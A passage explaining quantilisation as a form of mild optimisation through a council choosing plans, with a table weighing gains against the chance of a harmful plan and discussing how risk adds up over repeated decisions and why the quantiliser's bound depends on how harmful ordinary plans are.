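| Method | Typical gain in the measured average | Chance of the harmful plan | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
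| Ordinary choice | 0 | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 1.8 standard deviations | 1% | 0.02 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 2.6 standard deviations | 10% | 0.2 |
| Maximiser | 3.2 standard deviations | 100% | 2 |

With q at 0.1, the council gets more than half the possible gain, and her expected loss is a hundredth of what it would be under full optimisation. This is the worst case for a quantiliser, because all the harm comes from the very top of the ranking. If the harmful plan were in the lower nine tenths, the quantiliser would never choose it.

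The guarantee depends on how harmful the ordinary actions are. If officials' usual plans lowered her welfare by 0.5 on average, the limit at q = 0.1 would be a loss of 5, more than she has. Risks also add up over repeated decisions. A council that made 100 such choices, each with a 1 per cent chance of a disaster, would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

A quantiliser limits additional harm but does nothing to raise the minimum. If it ranks plans by average welfare, it will tend to favour plans with a high average. A council could instead rank them by a fixed α or a smooth minimum, and so combine concern for the people it can see with some protection for those it can't. The quantiliser would still be choosing among ordinary plans, so it couldn't choose the clinic if no official would ever think of proposing it.
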